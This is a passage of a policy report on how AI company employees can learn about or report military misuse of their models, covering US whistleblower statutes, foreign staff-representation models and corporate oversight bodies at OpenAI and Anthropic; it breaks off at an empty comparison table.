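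Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and favored risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race, and that she would rather rely on independent assessors. The conflict is real, since a supplier gains if the military fears falling behind. But the companies have test results on unreleased models that outsiders lack, so an independent assessor would still need their cooperation.

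The forecasts presumably draw on research by staff who may never see them. Even if an official classified a forecast, management could usually still show staff the company's own test results it was based on.

Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies the effects of machine learning on military conflict, thinks the contracts cast doubt on the companies' red lines. All four companies agreed to refine their models for areas that include "autonomous systems," and she points out that Anthropic and OpenAI went on to claim firm limits on autonomous weapons. "Autonomous systems" is too broad a phrase to show a contradiction, because it covers drones that carry supplies as well as drones that fire missiles. Employees can still ask management specifically which autonomous systems their company's models were meant for.

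She has better support for her argument that the companies worked much more closely with the military than people had understood. If the exercises and briefings took place as planned, some employees at each company talked with military officials about how to use AI. Their colleagues could at least ask how many people took part and which sessions were unclassified.

### The oversight section that xAI's papers lack

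The Intercept found no counterpart to OpenAI's redacted "System Oversight" section in the papers it received on xAI and Google. An xAI employee might conclude that nobody at her company checks how the military uses Grok.

It would be premature to conclude that xAI has no oversight section like OpenAI's, because OpenAI's comes from an amendment on classified deployment, and the government had not yet released the equivalent papers for the other companies. The released xAI papers mainly concern prototypes, and neither side may have thought those needed an oversight section. xAI's later agreement could contain one, or it could leave oversight entirely to the Pentagon. OpenAI asked the Pentagon to make its agreement available to all AI companies, and the unreleased papers might show whether xAI accepted any of the same terms.

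Even a released page may not be the final text. The government says this about the page on OpenAI's "mission models". An employee who finds a troubling clause in the released papers would first have to confirm that it is still in force.

### What an employee can learn from a contract

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that the government increasingly sets the rules for military AI through contracts with suppliers instead of laws or regulations. She calls this "regulation by contract" and doubts that it suits issues such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. If she is right, an employee who has read every relevant law may still not know what their company has allowed.

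Public spending records are a poor substitute for the agreements themselves. HigherGov lists a potential value of $1,999,999 for OpenAI's 2025 agreement, about one percent of the $200 million ceiling the Pentagon announced. The entry may count only money already committed, but it would mislead anyone who took it for the size of the deal. Poulson also reports, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, that the public records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts had been silently deleted. A defense official later justified the deletion by citing national security exceptions in the procurement rules.

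The released contracts contain much more than these databases, but they don't show how anyone used a model. The Intercept asked for contracts, and if anyone requested prompts from a classified network, the government would almost certainly withhold them as classified. Most of what the public knows about how the models are used comes from reporters. In March, for example, the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's services for "target identification" while bombing Iran.

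OpenAI's employees are better able to evaluate a contract than xAI's, because OpenAI has published its red lines and part of the contract text that is supposed to enforce them, and employees can compare the two. However, OpenAI chose which paragraphs to publish, and only the lawsuit revealed that its engineers could work in combatant commands. What the company publishes and what the government releases therefore complement each other.

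xAI's staff have only the standard their company accepted, "all lawful use", and no published contract language to set beside it. The company might argue that there is little to explain, since it promised the public no special limits and cannot be breaking any. That may be true of the permitted uses. Its employees could still reasonably ask who monitors Grok on the classified networks, whether the government version refuses less than the public one, and whether xAI's own engineers work alongside military users. OpenAI has answered the last of these questions in public for its own models, so classification alone is unlikely to prevent xAI from doing the same.

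## Legal channels for a cleared employee who sees wrongdoing

Suppose a cleared engineer at an AI company maintains its model on a classified military network. While tracing a fault, she reads a log suggesting that officers are using the model to follow Americans' movements, which her company has publicly ruled out. She can't tell her team, but federal law lets her report it to certain officials and bars her employer and the government from punishing her for doing so. How well the law protects her depends largely on whether the customer is an intelligence agency or another part of the Pentagon.

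### What each statute covers

Section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code protects contractors' staff against reprisals in ordinary defense work. Section 3234 of title 50, *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, is the equivalent for intelligence work. Section 3341(j) of the same title deals with officials who retaliate by taking away a clearance.

A separate procedure, set out in overlapping versions in section 416 of title 5 and section 3033 of title 50, lets employees bring an "urgent concern" about intelligence activities to Congress. PolicyRisk, a website that republishes federal law, carries the two sections as *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* and *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

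| Channel | Who is covered | What counts as wrongdoing | Who may receive the report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 4701 | Staff of Pentagon contractors and subcontractors, except on intelligence work | Violations of law, rule or regulation related to a contract; gross mismanagement of a contract; gross waste; abuse of authority; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Members and committees of Congress, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office, Pentagon contract managers, law enforcement, courts, company officials who handle misconduct | Reinstatement, back pay and damages; a lawsuit against the company |
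| Section 3234 | Staff of contractors and subcontractors to the main intelligence agencies | Violations of federal law, rule or regulation; mismanagement; gross waste; abuse of authority; the same kind of danger | The director of national intelligence, inspectors general, responsible supervisors at the agency or company, the intelligence committees and their members | Whatever enforcement the president provides |
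| Section 3341(j) | Federal employees and contractors' staff | The same as section 3234 | The director of national intelligence, inspectors general, supervisors in her chain of command or at the contracting agency; Congress through the urgent-concern route | Appeals within the executive branch; damages of up to $300,000 |
| Urgent concern | Employees of intelligence agencies and of their contractors | Serious or flagrant problems, abuses or violations of law or executive order in an intelligence activity; false statements to Congress; reprisals | An inspector general, then the intelligence committees | Delivery to Congress |

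None of these lists includes journalists.

### If she works for a military command

Section 4701 gives the engineer the strongest protection. She only has to reasonably believe that the log is evidence of a violation, so she stays protected even if it turns out that a classified legal opinion allowed the practice.

If her company fires her for reporting, she has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to order a remedy or refuse one. If the agency refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She can't sign these rights away in an employment contract.

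The company can't excuse a reprisal by saying a Pentagon official asked for it, unless the official was acting within his authority and issued a "nondiscretionary directive", which leaves the company no choice. An order to remove the employee from a classified network might qualify.

### If she works for an intelligence agency

Section 4701 excludes anything an employee discovers while working for the intelligence community. The National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency belong to both the intelligence community and the Pentagon, so different laws may cover two engineers who both do Pentagon work for the same company.

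Those laws may also leave a gap. Section 4701 excludes the intelligence branches of the armed services because they are part of the intelligence community. But section 3234 names only six agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and otherwise covers units that the president has designated as mainly doing intelligence work. An engineer who supports an Army intelligence unit would have to find out whether the president has designated it.

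Section 3234 is broader in some ways. In 2022, Congress removed the word "gross" before "mismanagement", and later that year it added responsible officials at the employing company to the list of people who may receive a report. But the remedy is much weaker. Congress told the president to enforce the section, following the procedures for federal employees as far as possible, and the section does not mention lawsuits. An engineer whose report embarrasses an intelligence agency would therefore depend on the executive branch to defend her.

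### Retaliation through the clearance

The government can end a cleared employee's classified work by suspending or revoking her clearance, without asking her company to fire her. Section 3341(j) forbids agency officials to do this in retaliation for a lawful report. *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, an official guide, tells employees to take complaints about such retaliation to their agency's inspector general.

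An employee who loses her clearance after reporting wrongdoing has 90 days to appeal to the contracting agency. She wins if her report contributed to the decision, unless the agency shows that it would probably have made the same decision without the report. In judging whether the agency has shown this, the reviewer must give "the utmost deference" to its view of the security threat. If she loses, she has 60 days to appeal to the director of national intelligence. This section of the law does not provide for an appeal to a court, which is consistent with the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan*.

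A cleared employee can't appeal a suspension of her clearance for up to a year if the agency says it is investigating her. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that the extension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. She could easily lose her job after a year without network access, even if the investigation clears her.

A cleared employee's legal protection also depends on whom she tells. Section 3234, which protects her job, covers a report to a company official who is responsible for the subject. Section 3341(j), which protects her clearance, covers reports to supervisors in her own chain of command and at the contracting agency, but not to a compliance officer elsewhere in the company. If she reports only to the compliance officer, her job may be protected but her clearance is not. An inspector general is the safer choice because both sections cover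 reports to one.

### Taking an urgent concern to Congress

To use the urgent-concern route, the engineer reports to the inspector general of the intelligence community. If she works for the National Security Agency or one of three other Pentagon intelligence agencies, she can go to the Pentagon's inspector general instead. She must report in writing, and the inspector general must help her write the report if necessary.

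Once an engineer confirms that she intends to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether her complaint appears credible. The *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, describes an older rule, under which the 14 days start when the complaint arrives. Congress changed that rule in December 2024, so an engineer who relied on the summary could think the 14 days had started when they had not. The inspector general sends the complaint and the finding to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward them to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

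If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the employee may contact the committees herself, but she must first get directions from the agency head, through the inspector general, on how to do so securely. The law sets no deadline for those directions and does not allow judicial review. In the meantime, she may tell committee members or their staff that she has filed a complaint and when, but not what it contains.

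This route could cover tracking Americans with phone data, a common red line, because that is plausibly an intelligence activity. Another common red line, drones that attack without human approval, is harder to fit into that category, so an engineer who saw such a drone would probably have to rely on section 4701.

An earlier case depended on the definition. In 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's phone call with a foreign leader. The Department of Justice's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the director did not have to send the complaint to the committees. It said that such complaints of alleged crimes should go to the Department of Justice instead.

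Congress responded by giving inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what is an urgent concern, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower* (2022) explains. It also widened the definition in section 3033 to cover any intelligence activity of the federal government. Government lawyers can no longer overrule an inspector general who considers a complaint urgent. If the inspector general decides the complaint isn't urgent, the engineer can't overrule that decision either.

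### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, tested the procedure in 2025 and 2026. *Tulsi Gabbard to declassify COVID coverup, Havana syndrome docs before exit* reported that she was about to leave office in June 2026 (Kopp, 2026).

An intelligence employee filed a whistleblower complaint on 21 May 2025, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. The complaint alleged that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified report for political reasons, and that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department, also for political reasons.

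Tamara Johnson, the acting inspector general, first decided that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true. On 9 June, after receiving new evidence, she wrote that the allegation about the report did not appear credible and that she could not assess the other one. Her office closed the case that month. The whistleblower still wanted to go to Congress but needed security directions from Gabbard's office. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, wrote in a letter that the inspector general's office had asked for those directions "at least monthly" (Bertrand, 2026, *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*).

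When Fox took over in October, Gabbard's general counsel told him that "complexity in the classification" had contributed to the delay. Fox called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive ever involved in an urgent-concern complaint to his office. Officials would normally describe such a report to congressional leaders only in person, so a written complaint about it needed unusual handling. Fox raised the matter with Gabbard in December. She said she hadn't known about it and promised to provide the directions as soon as practicable.

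Gabbard gave final approval on 30 January 2026. Fox hand-delivered the complaint to Congress on the evening of Monday 2 February, 257 days after the whistleblower filed it. Several members of the Gang of Eight, the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees, read it with some of their staff and had to return it. Associated Press' *Complaint accuses Gabbard of playing politics with intelligence, which spy agency rejects* (2026) also gives Monday as the first day, but Bertrand gives Tuesday. Fox's office planned to show it to the remaining members on Wednesday 4 February.

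Gabbard's office denied the allegations and denied withholding the complaint. It blamed the delay on a long legal review of the classified details and the 2025 government shutdown. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said that getting the complaint had taken the Gang of Eight "six months of negotiation" and that Gabbard had broken a promise to protect whistleblowers. His House counterpart, Jim Himes, read the complaint and said he was concerned about its contents and the delay.

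Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, called the episode an attempt to smear Gabbard. He said Johnson and Fox had both found the complaint not credible. That overstates Johnson's finding, because she reached no view on the second allegation. Fox said he would probably not have treated the complaint as an urgent concern, in which case it would never have reached Congress.

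The whistleblower's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, said there was no justification for the delay. On 3 February he was still waiting for directions on how to approach the full intelligence committees. He said officials had also raised executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications confidential.

The outside evidence doesn't settle whether Gabbard's office delayed on purpose, but the procedure would have allowed it to. The complaint was about Gabbard, yet the whistleblower needed directions from her office, which had no deadline for giving them, and the whistleblower could not ask a court to intervene. Section 416 lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return a complaint to the inspector general, who then sends it to the director of national intelligence, but this doesn't help when the complaint is about the director. For a Pentagon agency, the inspector general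 also sends it to the defense secretary, so he could still receive an engineer's complaint about a use of AI that he had approved.

This was a single, exceptionally sensitive complaint, and a report about a model on a Secret network might move much faster. Still, the engineer would be unwise to count on Congress hearing from her in time to stop an operation.

### When the use breaks a promise but not the law

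The log might instead show a use that her company's policy forbids but the law allows. For example, an agency may have bought Americans' location data and asked the model to search it. A company policy is not a law, rule or regulation, so unless she reasonably believes the search is illegal, she would have to show that it fits another category.

The category of danger to public health or safety doesn't require a violation. It might cover a model that makes too many mistakes for its task, such as one that confuses apartment buildings with barracks, but it is unclear whether "public" includes people abroad. The category fits surveillance poorly because the harm is mostly to privacy.

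She has a better case if the use breaks a limit in the contract. Section 4701 covers abuse of authority, which it defines as an arbitrary and capricious exercise of authority that is inconsistent with the Pentagon's mission or with the successful performance of a contract. An officer's order arguably fits that definition if the officer knows the contract forbids the use. The Pentagon could reply that a lawful use with a military purpose is neither arbitrary nor contrary to its mission. A court would probably require more than a breach of contract.

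Under section 3234, a cleared employee could argue that ignoring an agreed limit is mismanagement, which no longer has to be "gross" to qualify. She would then have broader protection on paper but a weaker remedy. A serious "problem" or "deficiency" can also be an urgent concern even if it breaks no law, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An inspector general could easily decide that an objection to lawful surveillance is such a difference of opinion.

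What she can report therefore depends largely on what her company negotiated. OpenAI's published limits largely repeat existing rules, so a breach of them may also be a violation she can report. A use that ignores Google's "should not be used" clause may not breach anything, and xAI has published no limits. An engineer at one company could therefore have a plausible case over a search of location data when an engineer at another would have none over the same search.

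### Whom she can tell at work

None of these statutes lets the engineer describe the classified use to a manager, company lawyer or colleague who lacks a clearance or need-to-know. Section 3234 protects only a "lawful disclosure". Section 4701 doesn't use that phrase, but it limits what an employer may do to her and doesn't authorize anyone to receive secrets. Even if a statute lists supervisors as recipients, she still needs the approval that her nondisclosure agreement requires.

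A cleared employee who sees wrongdoing can tell a cleared manager whose duties under the contract include investigating misuse. She can also tell a cleared company lawyer if an authorized person has determined that the lawyer needs the information for that work. A company could arrange this in advance by naming both the manager and the lawyer in the contract. Otherwise, she may have to ask the government's security officials for permission to consult someone about the government's conduct. A private lawyer also needs authorization, at least for the classified details.

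A cleared employee can tell an uncleared manager about unclassified facts, such as a contract clause she thinks is too vague. If she isn't sure which facts are classified, the inspector general is the safest person to ask.

Since December 2024, the law has also protected people who go to an intelligence agency's inspector general with classified information they aren't cleared to see. If an uncleared colleague overhears the engineer and reports it following the security procedures, the law treats the report as authorized. Lexaris' *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, another copy of section 416, shows that this is true even under section 798, the criminal statute on communications intelligence. The colleague still may not copy the log or take it home.

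### California's SB 53 and a proposed federal law

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower rules cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes many engineers. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue.

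A report under SB 53 must concern a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", defined roughly as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes lawful federal activity, which rules out most of what a classified customer would do with a model. SB 53 could be more useful for reporting the company's own conduct. If an engineer learned that the company had skipped tests promised in its published safety framework, she might be able to report that without mentioning any military use.

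The California law lets companies redact their published safety documents to protect national security. Because it is a state law, it can't authorize anyone to give classified information to the state's attorney general.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress has not passed it, and the bill lapses if that doesn't happen by 3 January 2027. It would protect AI workers generally, including contractors, when they report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court.

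The bill would protect staff on purely commercial projects, whom neither contractor statute covers. It would help the cleared engineer less. It might give her a claim if she were dismissed for reporting a dangerous use that breaks no law, but it would not authorize a regulator or manager to receive classified information.

### Employees who were never told

All of these laws apply to employees who already have information. Section 4701 protects an employee who discloses what she "reasonably believes is evidence" of wrongdoing. Her uncleared colleague has nothing to disclose because he hasn't read the logs, and neither his company nor the government has to give him any information. Section 4701 requires contractors to tell their employees in writing about their right to report, but not about how anyone uses the model.

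An uncleared employee who suspects wrongdoing can complain to the inspector general of the intelligence community, who may receive complaints from "any person". An odd request to loosen a filter might justify a complaint. But if he knows only that a classified contract exists, he can hardly describe a violation to investigate. Even if a cleared engineer reports what she saw and an inspector general agrees with her, he may never find out, because she still can't tell him about the classified use.

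## Cleared staff representatives and company directors

An engineer who isn't allowed to know how the military uses her company's model might still trust a stand-in body, which is a person or group allowed to see classified information on behalf of people who can't. Germany has one for public employees, and Britain has one for intelligence officers. American rules for contractors also separate company directors who can see classified information from those who can't, but the purpose is to protect the information rather than to inform anyone.

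### Germany's committee for classified matters

German public employees elect staff councils. Their offices must inform the councils about many workplace decisions and need their consent for some. When a decision involves classified information, section 125 of the Federal Staff Representation Act replaces the council with a small committee of cleared members. The section's heading in the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Novellierung des Bundespersonalvertretungsgesetzes* (2021), translates as "committee for classified matters and procedure". The Bundestag passed the bill on 22 April 2021, and the upper house chose not to send it to mediation, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Novellierung des Bundespersonalvertretungsgesetzes* (2021). Older guides cite section 93 of the 1974 act, which the new one repealed.

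The committee takes over from the full council when a matter is classified at VS-Vertraulich, the second lowest of Germany's four grades, or higher. The full council still handles matters at the lowest grade. A council usually represents two groups, civil servants and other employees, and each group may have at most one member on the committee. Even a large council's committee can therefore have only two members, and both need government authorization to see material at the relevant grade. Bavaria has almost the same rule for its own public employees in Article 93 of Gesetze Bayern's *BayPVG*.

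If a council has no cleared members and can't form a committee in time, the committee of a higher-level council acts in its place. Local offices below a regional authority never form their own committees, so the regional council's committee acts for them. Employees in these offices may never have met the person who represents them.

The committee has the council's rights over the classified matter. Suppose an agency wants to introduce a classified AI system that also records how fast its analysts work. Technology that monitors employees' performance normally needs the council's consent, so the agency would have to seek the committee's consent instead. If they disagreed, the dispute could go to a conciliation board made up of a chair and one person from each side, all with clearance. Meanwhile, the agency could take provisional steps on matters that could not wait. Politically accountable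 officials still make the final decision in some cases.

These powers cover working conditions. The committee could object to the recording of analysts' speed, but it would have no say over whether analysts use the system to choose targets. It may not see everything relevant to the recording, because the highest authority in the department can withhold documents from both the committee and the conciliation board if disclosure would harm the country or break an international obligation. If the committee challenges this in court, the authority has to show that disclosure would plausibly do one or the other.

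The committee can tell its colleagues very little. Its members have a duty of secrecy, and the staff assembly, where all employees of an office meet, may not discuss matters classified VS-Vertraulich or higher. The section doesn't even require the committee to report that it has dealt with a classified matter. Employees therefore vote for the council without being able to judge how its members handled such matters.

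The act covers federal offices, public-law bodies and federal courts, and has special rules for the foreign and domestic intelligence services. It does not cover private companies, even those that supply the government.

### What private works councils get instead

Employees of private companies in Germany can elect a works council under a separate law, the Works Constitution Act, which does not provide for a cleared committee. The council has a right to the information it needs for its work, and its members must keep business secrets that the employer has identified as confidential. Government secrets fall under other rules, which require a member to have a clearance and a reason for access, like any other employee.

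In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, the works council also appoints an economic committee of three to seven people from the company. Management must inform the committee about matters such as finances, investment and production plans, unless this would endanger business secrets. The committee discusses these matters with management and reports to the works council.

An economic committee might therefore learn that an AI company had signed a large defense contract, what it was worth and how many engineers it needed. If management withheld information, the dispute could go to a conciliation board. These rights give private-sector employees a better claim to business facts than most American AI workers have, but they don't help employees learn how a customer uses a model on a classified network.

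### The British Staff Counsellor

British intelligence officers can consult a Staff Counsellor in confidence. The post grew out of the case of Michael Bettaney, an MI5 officer convicted in 1984 of trying to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. During a debate on the official inquiry into the case, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher promised to consider appointing someone outside the security service to whom its members could take worries about their work. She announced the first counsellor, Sir Philip Woodfield, on 2 November 1987 in a written answer reproduced in Statewatch's *Security and intelligence* (1991).

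Woodfield was to see "all relevant documents" and speak to any level of management in each service. Members could come to him if ordinary discussions with their managers had not settled their concerns. He could make recommendations to the head of the service and to the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant. He would report at least once a year to the prime minister and, as appropriate, to the foreign and home secretaries.

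*Staff Counsellor for the Security and Intelligence Services* (Cameron, 2016), the prime minister's announcement, describes a somewhat broader office. Cameron said that any member of the agencies could consult the counsellor about a matter of conscience, or about a personal grievance or other problem that remained unresolved internally. Staff in some other departments could raise matters of conscience connected with their access to intelligence. He did not mention employees of private suppliers.

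The counsellor can help with conduct that troubles an employee but breaks no law, which is where American whistleblower laws are weakest. A British intelligence officer can raise a matter of conscience and doesn't need to allege a violation. If the officer has misunderstood an operation, a counsellor who has read the documents can reassure him without anyone making an accusation.

The office is independent of the agencies' chains of command, but its holders come from the same part of government. Julian Miller, whom Cameron appointed in 2016, had been deputy national security adviser and had run the staff that writes intelligence assessments. His experience would help him know which documents to ask for, but it might also make an officer doubt that he would question a practice his former colleagues had approved. No statute establishes the office, so a prime minister could change or abolish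 it without asking Parliament.

The Staff Counsellor cannot order an agency to stop anything, and the public can't tell how often a Counsellor has persuaded an agency to change what it was doing. When Thatcher was asked how Woodfield would make his work known to members of Parliament, she replied that governments did not comment publicly on security and intelligence matters (Hansard, 1987). She later confirmed that she did not propose to publish his reports (Hansard, 1989). An officer who comes forward has someone to talk to, but his colleagues learn nothing from the arrangement.

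An internal channel can also strengthen the case for secrecy outside it. In *R v Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords considered the prosecution of a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges counted the Staff Counsellor among the official channels he could have used, and held that the ban on unauthorized disclosure was compatible with freedom of expression. An AI company with a similar office could point to it when criticizing an employee who had gone to the press.

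### The union that the government rejected

In 1948 the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered General Electric to stop recognizing the United Electrical Workers as the representative of atomic workers in Schenectady, New York. General Electric ran the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory there for the commission. The commission suspected that some of the union's officials were loyal to the Communist Party. Time magazine reported that the commission had also barred the United Public Workers and reserved the right to decide which unions were acceptable on atomic projects.

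In its report to Congress, the Atomic Energy Commission (1951) said it considered the union officials' authority over employees on classified work a possible threat to security. The officials did not work for General Electric, and the commission did not accuse them of seeing secrets. Its policy applied to union officials responsible for bargaining "whether or not any access" to restricted information or areas was involved, so a union could not avoid the policy by promising to keep its officials away from the laboratory's secrets.

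The union sued General Electric and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. A federal district judge in Washington dismissed the case, *United Electrical, Radio & Machine Workers of America v. Lilienthal*, in 1949. He held that the Atomic Energy Act authorized the commission's action and that the court would not interfere with a decision the law left to the commission's discretion.

General Electric had offered laid-off workers jobs on the atomic project, including at Knolls. Electrical Union News (1949), the union's local newspaper, told them they could insist on jobs covered by the union instead, and blamed a "conspiracy" between the commission and the company. The newspaper was a party to the dispute, and the commission's report describes an order to General Electric, not a joint plan. But an employer in General Electric's position would be unlikely to regret a government order to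 stop bargaining with a difficult union.

The commission did not object to unions in general. From September 1948 it let contractors outside Oak Ridge, Tennessee, recognize them, and by the end of 1950 other unions represented atomic workers in Schenectady. Their members could bargain over pay and hours, but the commission had the final say on security rules. Unions and contractors also pledged not to stop work while a panel appointed by the president handled a dispute.

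The Atomic Energy Commission also had to decide who could attend when bargaining involved classified facts. Workers were often represented by paid union officials who did not work at the plant and might have no clearance. Managers and workers with clearances sometimes met separately to discuss those facts, and the unions complained that this deprived members of their most experienced negotiators. The commission conceded that it was still looking for a better procedure. It had fewer problems with neutral outsiders, and it cleared several mediators, arbitrators and labor board examiners.

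Most negotiations, though, did not involve classified facts. Many arbitrators handled disputes without a clearance, and the labor board could hold its hearings in public. An AI company could similarly let uncleared representatives handle most questions about a military contract and bring in a cleared one only for questions that involve classified facts.

The 1948 order came from a government agency with unusually broad powers over atomic energy, at a time of intense fear of communism. It does not show that the Pentagon could reject a union at OpenAI or Google today. But the government can still control who represents staff on secret matters because it decides who receives a clearance, and the Supreme Court's decision in *Egan* leaves a rejected representative little chance of court review.

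### Directors who agree not to know

American contractor rules don't require a company's directors to know as much about a classified project as the engineers working on it, even though directors supervise the company's management. Before granting a facility clearance, the government looks at everyone with the power to influence the company's classified work. Under Part 117, it can let the company exclude some of these people from access to classified information instead of clearing them.

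The board excludes directors or officers from access to classified information by passing a resolution that names them. The resolution affirms that they do not need classified information, will not have it and can effectively be kept from it, and that their positions do not let them harm the company's performance of classified contracts. The company gives the government a copy. The board can also exclude a director from only the higher levels, for example from Top Secret information if he has a Secret clearance. It can't exclude the senior management official, the facility security officer or the insider threat official.

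A parent company can also be excluded from classified information. The subsidiary that does the classified work holds the facility clearance, and the parent's directors agree to stay uninformed. It is therefore hard to tell from an organization chart which of a group's directors can learn about a classified contract.

An excluded director can still read unclassified contract terms, ask about the company's red lines and vote on whether to take government business. But to find out whether the Pentagon crossed a red line, the board may have to rely on the few people with clearances. If these are the executives who negotiated the contract, the directors depend on the people they are supposed to supervise. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors are also expected to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main legal risks. An excluded director can ask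 whether a monitoring system exists and who runs it, but she can't check its findings.

### Outsiders who run foreign-owned contractors

The Pentagon sometimes needs a contractor that a foreign company owns. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares but hands its voting rights to American citizens with clearances. The government must approve these proxy holders, who normally have had no connection with the company or its owner. They join the board and run the business independently of the owner. The owner still profits from the company and can keep a say in a few major decisions, such as selling or dissolving it. Leonardo DRS, an American defense contractor with an Italian parent, has worked under such an agreement.

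A voting trust is similar, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares. The government can accept less restrictive arrangements in which the owner keeps more influence and may have its own representative on the board. Cleared outside directors serve alongside that representative to keep classified information from reaching the owner.

All these arrangements require a government security committee, which is a permanent committee of the company's board. Its members are the proxy holders, trustees or outside directors, and the cleared company officers who are also directors. They must ensure that the company protects classified and export-controlled information and that it investigates and reports violations. The facility security officer advises them, and the company reports to the government every year on how it has followed the agreement.

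As directors, proxy holders owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care, so they have to look after the owner's legitimate financial interests. The agreement also makes them responsible to the US government for protecting classified information. They owe no comparable duty to employees. If they learned that a military customer was misusing a product, they might end the contract, but they would not have to tell staff why.

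Proxy agreements answer one objection to stand-in bodies by showing that a company can function when most of the people with a stake in it don't know what it does. Foreign owners accept this because they can trust the proxy holders to protect their investment and can measure the results in money. An AI company's staff would want a proxy to protect a promise, such as a ban on mass surveillance, and a good financial report would not show whether the proxy had kept it.

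### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest the company has to a board-level check on its models. OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee in September 2024, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone. Management was to brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release until management had dealt with its concerns.

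When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California secured commitments about its Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It can require safety measures or halt a release. The company's directors must also consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. In principle, this gives the committee more independence from commercial pressure than most boards have.

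Nakasone, a retired Army general, led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until early 2024, so he must have had a high clearance then. OpenAI has not said publicly whether he has one now or whether the Pentagon has given him access to details of the company's classified work. Even with a clearance, he would need a task under the contract to see those details, and the published terms don't give the committee one. None of the committee's other three members is publicly known to hold a clearance.

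The members don't need clearances to examine some of the most important questions. They could compare a government version's test results, which are usually unclassified, with the public model's and object before delivery. But the committee's power to halt a "release" may not cover a model supplied to a single customer on a closed network. OpenAI could settle this by stating that every government version needs the same review as a public launch.

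The committee has less power once the model is in use, because the president's June memorandum limits what OpenAI itself may block or change. The committee would also depend on the company's cleared researchers and managers to report problems, and they could give uncleared members only an unclassified account.

Nakasone used to direct the National Security Agency, so he would probably know what to ask about signals intelligence. Employees who worry about the agency's surveillance might still prefer to have someone who never ran it ask on their behalf. OpenAI could address both concerns by seeking clearance for a second committee member without a government background, if the contract gave that person a task.

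### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a clearance and sits on the board. Chris Liddell, who joined the board in February 2026, was a White House deputy chief of staff during Trump's first term. That job normally requires a clearance, but Anthropic has not said whether he still has one. The company has not published a list of cleared or excluded directors.

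The board can approve or refuse government contracts, and it could instruct management to seek better monitoring. It can't see what Pentagon users asked Claude, because Anthropic has no such record. Amodei, however sincere, is also poorly placed to represent staff on this subject, because he negotiated with the Pentagon and would be checking his own decisions.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. It can elect a majority of the directors, and Anthropic must notify it of certain major decisions. It exists to keep the company to its mission of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. One trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a research institute on defense policy, and has advised the Pentagon as a member of its Defense Policy Board. He may well have held a clearance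 for that work, but there is no public confirmation that he has one for his work with Anthropic.

The trustees choose directors but don't manage contracts. If they thought the board had accepted dangerous military terms, they could replace directors when seats became available, which might be long after the customer had received the model. Before then, they could read the unclassified terms if the company shared them. Anthropic has published no rule giving the Trust a role in approving or monitoring classified work, so the trustees have no evident need to know.

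Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in the charter and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct. Employees may well be among those people, but under the statute the balancing requirement creates no duty to them, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. Directors can therefore act on employees' concerns about military use, but this legal form gives employees no way to make them do so.

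### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Access to classified facts | Independence | Power to stop work | Duty to report to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
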